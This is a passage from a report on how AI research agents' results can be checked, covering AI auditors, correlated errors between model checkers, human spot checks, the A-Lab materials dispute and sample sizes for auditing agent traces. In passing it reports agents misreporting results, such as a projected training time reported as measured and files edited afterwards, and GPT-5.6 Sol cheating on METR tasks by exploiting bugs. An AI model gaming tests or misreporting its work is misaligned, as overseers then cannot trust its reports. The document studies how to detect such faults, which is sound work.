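A paper can also leave room for several reasonable analyses. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce a 2022 study of stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study found that stars with few heavy elements crowd towards the centre, and estimated the spread of this population at about 2.7 kiloparsecs (8,800 light years). The agents confirmed the crowding in every run but could not reproduce that estimate.

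The published description left three choices open: which stars to include, whether to leave out the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a small known bias in the satellite's distance measurements. The first choice had three options and the others had two each, which made 12 possible analyses. The researchers specified all 12 before running them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one was about 2.70.

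If an agent had tried only one of the other 11 variants, it would have reported a failed reproduction. That would have shown that its analysis differed from the original, but not which of the two was wrong. The paper mentioned the correction that the matching variant used, and the agents had read that passage, but they did not recognise that the correction mattered for this estimate until they saw the 12 results side by side.

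A match can be just as misleading. If 12 results were spread evenly between 2.16 and 3.53, any published value in that range, right or wrong, would be within about 0.06 of one of them. An agent that tries variants until one matches has therefore confirmed almost nothing. The researchers avoided this by not using the published value to choose their variants or to decide when to stop. Even so, the match shows only that one reasonable analysis leads to 2.7, not that this analysis is better than the other 11.

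This study examined one number in detail, but the underlying problem seems to be common. In 11 of 13 other astronomy papers, all from *Nature*, the same team found at least one ambiguity that left more than one route from the data to the result. The team does not consider these ambiguities errors.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model instructed to look for faults in a piece of research. It can notice problems that nobody has written a rule for. Dong gave the 25 packages with consistent errors to an AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, which flagged 23 of them, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one package, the report gave 1,000 for a quantity that comes to 1. Two of the 23 flags were right only by luck, because the auditor's own calculation was wrong.

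The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 sound packages. Dong also had AI rate these 12 objections. It judged eight correct, because the packages had real defects that had slipped in by accident, such as a wrong unit label, and attributed the other four to mistakes by the auditor. When a study reports a checker's false alarms, meaning sound results that it flags as faulty, some may therefore be real faults that the people who ran the study overlooked.

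The same auditor did much worse at finding bugs in code. Dong measured its sensitivity, the share of faulty programs it flags, and let it read each program several times. A program counted as flagged if at least one reading found a serious problem.

| Programs | Readings | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8 by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General | 20 by models from three families | 48.2% | 36.0% |
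| Scientific, auditor told to check one step | 1 by one model | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Scientific, auditor told to check one step | 8 by one model | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Scientific, auditor given the whole problem | 8 by one model | 87.7% | 68.7% |

More readings find more bugs but also raise more false alarms. The instructions also matter. The last two rows cover the same programs, each of which solved one step of a larger problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the auditor often flagged the program for not solving all of it.

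The test itself partly explains the low sensitivity for general programs. Every faulty program had already passed a set of visible tests, which screened out programs with easy bugs. Two AI models also judged that the specification did not settle what the program should do in 44 of the 57 cases where the first three model families never flagged the bug.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scientific programs are faulty. At the rates in the fourth row, the auditor flags 73 of the faulty programs and 324 of the 900 sound ones, so only 18% of the flagged programs are faulty. Of the 603 programs it does not flag, 27 are faulty, or 4.5%, compared with 10% of all the programs. The auditor is some help in deciding which programs to check first, but a flag alone is not enough reason to reject work.

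Dong is an independent researcher working alone and has not had any human rate the auditor's findings. AI models made all the judgements that a program could not. The packages were small, and Dong planted the faults in them. However, Dong registered the main studies in advance and reported the hypotheses that failed.

The best evidence with human labels comes from *ReproBridge*, where the AI auditors did considerably better. The agents that reran the experiments could see the published numbers, so a matching number alone did not count as a success. To check whether the agent had really measured it, an auditor traced each number back to the output file, log and script, and flagged possible violations such as copying a value or computing the wrong statistic. A second AI role then tried to refute each violation before it could count.

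Two people independently checked 818 outcomes from eight randomly chosen papers, including outcomes that no AI auditor had flagged, and then agreed on a verdict for each. They found 39 invalid outcomes. An auditor based on OpenAI's Codex missed eight of these, and one based on Anthropic's Claude missed 15. Each auditor wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid outcomes. Accepting only the outcomes the Codex auditor passed would cut the share of invalid outcomes from 4.8% to 1.0%.

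In one of the violations, the agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a projection for the full dataset, and edited the files after the program had finished. Comparing numbers could not expose this because both the measured and reported times were within the accepted range. The evidence was in the record of what the agent had run.

An AI reviewer that sees only the paper has no access to such evidence. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using MechEvalAgent, a reviewer that reads the code, runs it, attempts a replication and tests whether the findings carry over to new cases. They applied it to 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the inner parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Agents had produced 20 of the projects, and people had produced ten.

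Human experts using the same checklists as MechEvalAgent, an automated checker, found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts missed. In one project, for example, the code meant to check whether an answer solved the task only checked whether the answer appeared in a list. MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checklist items. When the researchers took away its access to the code, or its ability to run the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average, and MechEvalAgent marked too many projects as failing.

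The 51 extra failures are impressive, but there are two reasons for caution. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them examined each project. MechEvalAgent also had three attempts at each project, and one failing verdict was enough to count as a failure. The experts did rate the quality of its assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

In the experiment in which 936 agents published 936 studies, agents that reviewed one another's manuscripts often overlooked errors in the code. In the final week, one participating laboratory set up a journal whose AI reviewers also ran the code. According to Times Higher Education, the organisers found that this "caught flaws missed by text-only AI review". The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, in *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), reports that checking important objections against the code and data reversed the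 main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. It does not make clear whether these were the studies' conclusions or the reviewers'.

In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared several AI reviewers on claims from 300 papers that human annotators had assessed. A model that judged the claims in a single step accepted 29.6% of those that the annotators considered flawed or questionable. Codex, which could look for evidence and run code, accepted 15.3%. FactReview, which has separate agents for the literature, derivations, code and experimental design, accepted 6.8%. The annotators started from a list of claims that FactReview's software had extracted, so the comparison may favour it a little. In a smaller test with 36 papers, human reviewers found 9.4 problems per paper with FactReview and 5.6 without it, and needed about a quarter of the time when they used it.

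An AI reviewer with access to the full record can still miss what a report leaves out. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes a test in which AI auditors checked research agents' reports against their traces. One report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of the true 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted referred to another file instead of giving the true value. In another project, the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The final report left out an earlier warning about this, and all three auditors missed the omission.

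### When checkers share errors

A second checker is only useful if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share *m* of faulty results. Write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. For each checker, these values have an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). Their covariance is the share of faults that both checkers miss, minus *m*². The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the variance, so

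share that both miss = *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 20% of the faults and their misses are unrelated (*r* = 0), 4% of the faults get past both. If *r* = 0.5, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as high. The second checker then has a 60% chance of missing a fault that the first one missed.

How large is *r* for language models? The table applies three measured values to this example.

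| Source | Models and task | Average *r* | Share that both miss if each misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten open-weight models choosing the better of two responses | 0.21 | 7% |
| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine models from seven families judging how two sentences relate | 0.39 | 10% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models choosing the better of two responses | 0.56 | 13% |

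The last column is only a rough guide because these correlations include every kind of error, while the formula needs the correlation between misses on faulty results alone. None of the tests involved auditing a research project.

In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. Adding more models would not help much, because with an average correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

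When two models fail on the same question, they also tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of questions, the models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. This is a different measure from *r*, but it matters for checking because a model that would have made the same mistake will mark it as correct, and so overrates models weaker than itself. Kim and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which used a measure that accounts for how confident the models were in each answer and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

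*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Hossain and colleagues found that changing the style of the prompt does not remove the shared errors. They disagree with Kim and colleagues about how much a shared developer matters, but the results of *ReproBridge* give some reason to avoid a checker from the same developer. Both of its AI auditors examined 2,604 matching results that three Claude models had produced from the original authors' code. The Codex auditor rejected 157 of them, and the Claude auditor rejected 45. The gap was much smaller for results from Google's Gemini, at 173 against 119. The Claude auditor may overlook the mistakes of other Claude models. But people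 checked only some of these verdicts, and Claude and Gemini may have made different kinds of mistakes.

Combining different methods looks more promising than combining different models. Dong also tested the AI auditor on 140 small data tables with planted faults, and compared it with a set of rules based on the data's documentation. The rules missed 48 tables and the auditor missed 75, but only 28 were missed by both. If the misses had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 26, and the correlation between them is about 0.07. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, two checkers with these miss rates would both have missed about 39 tables.

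The rules and the auditor complemented each other because they caught different kinds of faults. The auditor noticed, for example, that three atoms whose radii differ by up to 135 picometres cannot have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. No rule covered this fault, and noticing it required understanding what the columns meant. But the auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, the kind of fault that inflated the classifier's score, while a program can find exact duplicates every time. Dong chose the mix of faults, and the correlation would be different with another mix.

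## What human experts catch and miss

A program can find every duplicated row in a table, but deciding whether the duplicates undermine the claim takes some knowledge of the subject. Experts are most useful for judgments like this. They are much less dependable at noticing errors just by reading a paper, so a good spot check gives them a more specific task.

### The steps of a spot check

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions and asks a research agent to improve it. The agent has the model check each answer before sending it, and reports that this cuts wrong answers by a third.

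An expert starts by restating the claim in a form that could be false: given the same questions, the model sends a third fewer wrong answers with the check than without it. The expert should ideally write this down before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to settle for a weaker claim that the results happen to support.

Next, the expert finds the run that the claim is based on. The agent's log contains dozens of experiments, and the reported figure should come from one of them. In this case, it comes from a 500-question test in which the model gave 60 wrong answers without the check and 40 with it. The expert also looks for runs of the same comparison that the agent did not report.

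The third step is to read the scoring code and the trace. The code counts an answer as wrong only if it contradicts the company's own answer, so it never counts a refusal as wrong. In the trace, the expert sees that the model refused to answer 150 of the questions when it used the check and none when it did not.

The expert can now test another explanation, that the check only makes the model answer less often and cannot tell good answers from bad ones. If so, discarding 150 answers at random would work about as well. Without the check, 12% of the answers were wrong, so a random 350 would include 42 wrong ones on average. With the check there were 40, which is hardly any better.

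Finally, the expert asks whether the result answers the question. The company wanted to serve its customers better, but they got only 310 right answers with the check, compared with 440 without it.

A rerun would have confirmed both the 60 and the 40. Anyone who can read code could have found the refusals, but the last two steps require knowing what else might produce such a number and what the company needs it for.

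### Graders who know the question

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper, whose authors then grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the paper's findings because they are neither online nor in its training data.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One investigated whether a language model's "persona", its stable habits of behaviour, can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other sought a way to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days each.

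On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper got a 1 ("Strong Reject"). The TabPFN agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen knew from experience that these signals do not work, so the agent's observations were probably right, but a few failures cannot show that every other signal would fail. Nguyen also recognised the agent's recommended detector as a version of published methods, and noticed that the main text and an appendix described two different tests.

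In the personas paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait by counting words from a list of typical words. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this measure may be circular, because a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary.

The AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One asked how a fixed word list could distinguish verbosity from a text's topic. But the AI reviews mixed the most serious problems with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The human experts made clear which faults were fatal. The AI reviewers never accepted a draft, but since both papers were bad, this does not show that they could recognise a good one.

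Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable answer requires. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the failures as substantial findings.
- When reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of designing a better one.
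- They did not start over when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had about 110 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the personas agent stopped exploring after five hours although it had planned to spend 42.

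A second agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, made many of the same mistakes on the TabPFN question. Unlike the first agent, which underspent, it used up its budget in just over two days.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. An agent that writes an acceptable paper half the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. Both questions also came from the same kind of research, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might do better on questions that require less creativity.

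The graders were not neutral either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they are co-authors of the evaluation, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa wrote that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that Africa would have left out of a real review. The core team is known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. These biases may have lowered the scores, but they do not invalidate the specific objections, which other specialists can check. It would have helped to also give the graders a human answer to the same question, without telling them which was which.

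### Experts who redo the analysis

Kosmos is a research agent from Edison Scientific. It takes a dataset and a broad objective, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured its accuracy using 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They sorted the statements by origin and asked expert scientists to judge each one.

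The experts could not see the code or the publications that Kosmos had cited, so they had to run their own analysis or literature search before marking each statement as supported or refuted. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
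| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations did worst, probably because Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance, according to Mitchener and colleagues. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could easily be anywhere between 36% and 77%. But the pattern fits the shadow evaluations, where graders found that the agents ran their experiments competently but drew conclusions that did not follow from the results.

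An overall accuracy of 79.4% also means a reader has a lot to check. Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so about five of them would be wrong, and the report doesn't mark which ones.

Hiding the agent's code from experts keeps them from following its approach and repeating its mistakes. But it also makes a disagreement harder to interpret, since two reasonable analyses of the same data can give different answers, as they did for the stars near the centre of the Milky Way.

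The procedure may have slightly favored Kosmos. Experts could at first answer "unsure", but if they did so because a statement was badly formed or lacked information, they received a clarified version or more information and then had to decide. A reader of the original report would have had only the unclear statement. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages also do not measure whether Kosmos chose analyses worth doing.

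### Comparison with chance

A medical physics team that did not help build Kosmos tested it on radiation biology. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) reconstructed the analysis behind three of Kosmos's hypotheses and checked, for each one, how often randomly chosen genes would do as well.

The first hypothesis was about p53, a protein that helps cells respond to DNA damage. Kosmos proposed that cells in which certain repair-related genes are more active before irradiation have a predictably different p53 response afterwards. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of the five genes Kosmos had named in each of the four human cell lines with complete data. The rank correlation between this score and the p53 response was −0.40. They then repeated the calculation with 10,000 random sets of five genes, and 75.6% of these sets had a correlation at least as strong, whether positive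 or negative.

The formula for rank correlation explains why chance did so well. For four cell lines, it is

*ρ* = 1 − *D* / 10,

where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between the two ranks of each line. Four lines can be ranked in 24 ways. In nine of these *D* is 6 or less, so *ρ* is at least 0.40, and in another nine *D* is 14 or more, so *ρ* is −0.40 or lower. A correlation as strong as the one in the data therefore turns up by luck in 18 of 24 cases, or 75%. Even a perfect correlation would turn up in 2 of 24, or 8%, so no result from four cell lines could have passed the usual 5% threshold.

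Nusrat and Nusrat count this hypothesis as false, though they showed only that the data could not support it. A study with more cell lines might still find a connection. The difference between false and unsupported hardly matters for anyone deciding whether to rely on Kosmos's report.

The same comparison gave mixed results for the other two hypotheses. One was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly groups of other genes react to radiation in breast cancer cells. The other was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer will return after treatment.

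| What Kosmos proposed | Result | Random genes that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five repair-related genes predict the p53 response | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts how strongly one group of genes is suppressed | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts how strongly another group is activated | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
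| Twelve genes predict the order in which patients relapse | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.66% |
| The same twelve genes separate high from low risk | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37.4% |

The concordance is the share of patient pairs in which the one with the higher score relapses first, so guessing would give 0.5. The 12 genes did better than most random sets on this measure, but more than a third of random sets had a hazard ratio that separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as well. An ordinary significance test would not have revealed this, because it gave the 12 genes' hazard ratio a p-value of 0.007. Many genes are more active in fast-growing tumours, so almost any set of genes can predict relapse to some extent. Nusrat and Nusrat classified this hypothesis as uncertain.

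CDO1 is the study's success, but OGT, the other half of that hypothesis, did no better than chance. The CDO1 result could also be a coincidence. In a sample of 10,000 genes, 0.39% is 39 genes, and if Kosmos picked CDO1 by searching the same data for strong correlations, CDO1 would have beaten most random genes even without a real link. Nusrat and Nusrat used the data that Kosmos had analysed, so only new data can settle whether the link is real.

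### New materials or known ones?

The most public dispute over an automated laboratory was also about an alternative explanation. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) introduced A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. A-Lab chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, analysed the products and tried again if less than half of a sample was the intended compound. In 17 days, it apparently made 41 of 58 target materials.

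A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks at certain angles, which helps identify the crystal. To interpret the pattern, a program adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement. A good match doesn't prove that the model is correct, because different crystals can have almost the same pattern.

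Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis publicly soon after the paper appeared, as Chemistry World (2024) reports. Palgrave then joined a group at Princeton to examine all the products. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They counted 36 full successes among A-Lab's claims, including two that needed human help, and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

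- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly, often missing strong peaks.
- In 8 cases, the A-Lab team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one that fitted better.
- In 24 cases, the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and there was no evidence of the order.
- In 3 cases, the compound was correctly identified but already known.

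The third error concerned disorder in crystals. Magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own positions in an ordered crystal, but share the same positions at random in a disordered one. The databases that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to simulate. One target was an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. It should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The pattern instead matched a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for many years.

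For other targets, diffraction could not show whether A-Lab had made a new material. The predicted pattern of one target, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, was almost identical to that of a known disordered compound. Leeman and colleagues could explain the sample with the known compound and some tin oxide, without assuming a new material. In their view, anyone who claims a new material has to test whether known ones explain the data equally well. A-Lab's team had looked mainly for a match with the target.

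Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from the published graphs, and they do not regard their own fits as definitive. However, their best arguments rely on evidence that another chemist can easily confirm, such as a missing peak or an entry in a database of known crystals, and not on the fine details of a fit.

Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 with additional data and maintained that A-Lab had made the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a human could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

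In a formal correction, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the diffraction data inconclusive for four. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, and the paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

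The number 36 appears on both sides by coincidence, as the two lists differ and so do the questions. In the corrected article, Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in ordered or partly disordered form and the measured pattern cannot be fitted well without the target. By that standard, A-Lab usually made roughly what it set out to make. This is compatible with the criticism that its products were already known to science, which Szymanski and colleagues largely concede in the correction.

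The correction to the A-Lab article came more than two years after the first criticism, and the PubMed Central copy still opens with a summary that credits A-Lab with "41 novel compounds". The underlying mistake is still common. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) describes how prediction tools continue to present known disordered compounds as new ordered ones.

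According to Recatala Gomez (2026), A-Lab now also uses energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which measures the elements in a sample. This can show that a product contains the wrong elements or the wrong proportions, but not whether its atoms are ordered, because ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have the same composition.

### Deciding what counts as success

Much of the A-Lab dispute depended on the meaning of "new". The definition of "solved" had a similar effect when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if its cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

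METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Applying this definition takes judgement, because instructions rarely list every forbidden strategy. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR does not explain how it detected the attempts to cheat. It had access to the model's unedited reasoning, where a plan to cheat may be visible, but it does not say whether people or programs searched the records, or how many attempts they are likely to have missed. Detection errors also affect the lower estimate of the time horizon, 11.3 hours, because an undetected cheat counts as a success and raises the estimate, while a false alarm lowers it. The confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours may not account for these errors.

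METR did not trust any of its estimates, so it used additional benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

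### What reviewers overlook

The experts in these cases had plenty of time, a strong interest in the subject or a suspicion that something was wrong. Ordinary reviewers have less of all three. Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers found.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. Neither knowing the authors' names nor having to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many weaknesses reviewers caught.

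In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) sent a fictitious drug trial with ten major errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. This error matters most for validity, and the reviewers could have found it from the text alone, whereas many of research agents' errors are visible only in the code or the trace.

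Reviewers also disagree with one another. NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These figures are consistent with each other. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then each accepts about 12 or 13 papers that the other rejects, which is half of its list. Had both chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 37 papers, so they agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

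Experts can also defer to automated output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

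Checking a study is a different task from reading a mammogram, but a research agent's report can sway a reviewer in a similar way because it offers a finished answer with a fluent explanation. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that Kosmos supported its p53 hypothesis with a convincing account of the known biology, which would have made the four data points easy to overlook.

### What improves detection

Short training courses do not seem to help reviewers catch many more errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine planted major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Some then received training, which had only a small effect on how many errors they found in the other two.

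More reviewers help, though it is hard to know how much. A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors has a 29% chance of finding any given one. If that chance were the same for every error and the reviewers worked independently, three of them together would find

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 64%

of the errors. But some errors are easier to see than others. In the extreme case, each reviewer would find 86% of the easiest third and none of the rest. The average would still be 29%, but three reviewers together would find only about 33%. The truth must lie somewhere in between, and a fourth or fifth reader with the same material will mostly find the same faults again.

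Giving reviewers different material or a different task is probably more effective. The agent's code and trace reveal faults that are not visible in the paper. Software can also help. Reviewers found more problems when they used FactReview, and MechEvalAgent found failures that experts had missed.

In each of the successful checks in this section, the checkers worked out what the data would look like if the claim were false, then compared that with the actual data. Nusrat and Nusrat did this with random genes, and Leeman and colleagues did it with known compounds. A reviewer told to "find a known compound that explains this pattern" has a much more definite task than one asked whether the paper is sound.

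The simplest precaution against deference is to have experts reach their own answer before they see the agent's. The Kosmos evaluation did this only partly, because the experts saw each of the agent's statements, though not the analysis behind it. A stricter version would give them only the question and the data. That takes more time, so it makes most sense for the few claims on which a decision depends.

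Any organisation can also test its checkers, as the medical journals did, by slipping a few results with known faults into the sample. If the checkers find three out of ten, a clean report from them means much less than if they find nine.

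## How many results to check, and which ones

A reader who notices only three in ten faults can still give a meaningful all-clear by checking more results. Veterinary epidemiologists have long used this kind of calculation to decide whether a herd is free of a disease when they test only some of the animals and the test misses some infections.

### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose that a share *p* of the results in a large batch is faulty, and that the reader has sensitivity *s*, so they notice the fault in a faulty result with probability *s*. If the reader picks a result at random, it is faulty and they notice this with probability *ps*. They find nothing with probability 1 − *ps*, and *n* readings in a row all come up empty with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

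1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives this formula and solves it for the sample size. To find a fault with probability *C*, the reader needs

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *ps*)

readings, rounded up.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) used an AI monitor to search 1,601 traces of research agents for cheating, and the monitor flagged 39. If 1% of the 1,562 unflagged traces contain cheating, a reader who never misses it would need to read 299 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A reader who catches 70% of cases would need to read 427.

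| Share of faulty results | Perfect reader | Sensitivity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 199 |
| 2% | 149 | 213 | 498 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 998 |

For 95% confidence, 3 / (*ps*) is a good approximation. Halving either the fault rate or the reader's sensitivity doubles the work.

The right column is plausible, since the BMJ's reviewers found 29% of the planted errors. Agents' logs are also hard to interpret. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that researchers who looked through the logs often got the wrong impression.

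Another way to estimate *s*, besides planting faults, is to have two people read the same results separately. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, did this with 80 conversations between simulated customers and an AI agent that takes coffee orders. One reader flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. If all the flags are correct and the readers' misses are unrelated, the first reader's sensitivity is 8 / 9, or 89%, and the second's is 8 / 15, or 53%. These counts imply about 17 faulty conversations, one more than the readers found between them. Both sensitivity estimates are probably too high, because some faults are hard for everyone to see.

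The formula slightly overstates the work for a small batch, where every reading leaves fewer results to search. Let *N* be the size of the batch and *d* the number of faulty results in it. Each faulty result has a chance of *n* / *N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − *sn* / *N*. The chance of finding at least one is then about

1 − (1 − *sn* / *N*)ᵈ.

With *N* = 1,562 and *d* = 16, the perfect reader needs about 267 readings instead of 299, and the reader with a sensitivity of 0.7 needs about 381 instead of 427. A slightly more exact formula, which the US animal health service APHIS uses, gives 266 and 380.

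Batch size matters much more when the goal is to detect a fixed number of faults rather than a fault rate. In an example from APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, a test catches 86% of infections. Detecting an infection rate of 10% takes 33 animals whether the herd has 1,000 or 100,000. But detecting infection when 10 animals are infected takes 59 tests in a herd of 200 and 300 in a herd of 1,000. A laboratory that can tolerate a few bad results in a hundred can therefore check a small sample of even a huge batch, but if a single bad result is unacceptable, it has to read nearly everything. Even reading everything may not be enough. If two of the 1,562 traces are faulty, a reader with a sensitivity of 0.7 who reads them all has a 9% chance (0.3²) of missing both.

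### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose the reader with a sensitivity of 0.7 reads 427 traces and finds nothing. If 1% or more of the traces were faulty, this would happen at most 5% of the time, so the reader can rule out a fault rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Lower rates remain quite possible. If 0.5% of the traces were faulty, or about eight, the reader would still find nothing 22% of the time. In veterinary work, the 1% threshold is called the design prevalence, and Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, stress that it is a choice. Whoever commissions the check has to decide what fault rate would be high enough to matter.

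The 95% is also not the probability that the batch is clean, which depends on how likely this was beforehand. Suppose for simplicity that the batch either has no faults or has a fault rate of 1%. If the reader considered these equally likely, a clean sample raises the probability of no faults from 50% to 95%. If the reader started at 10%, because the same agent had cheated in most earlier batches, the probability after the clean sample is

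0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

A reader who wrongly objects to 1% of sound results will raise about four false alarms in a sample of 427 sound results. The formulas assume that someone investigates every objection until it is clear whether the fault is real, as vets do after a positive test for a rare disease.

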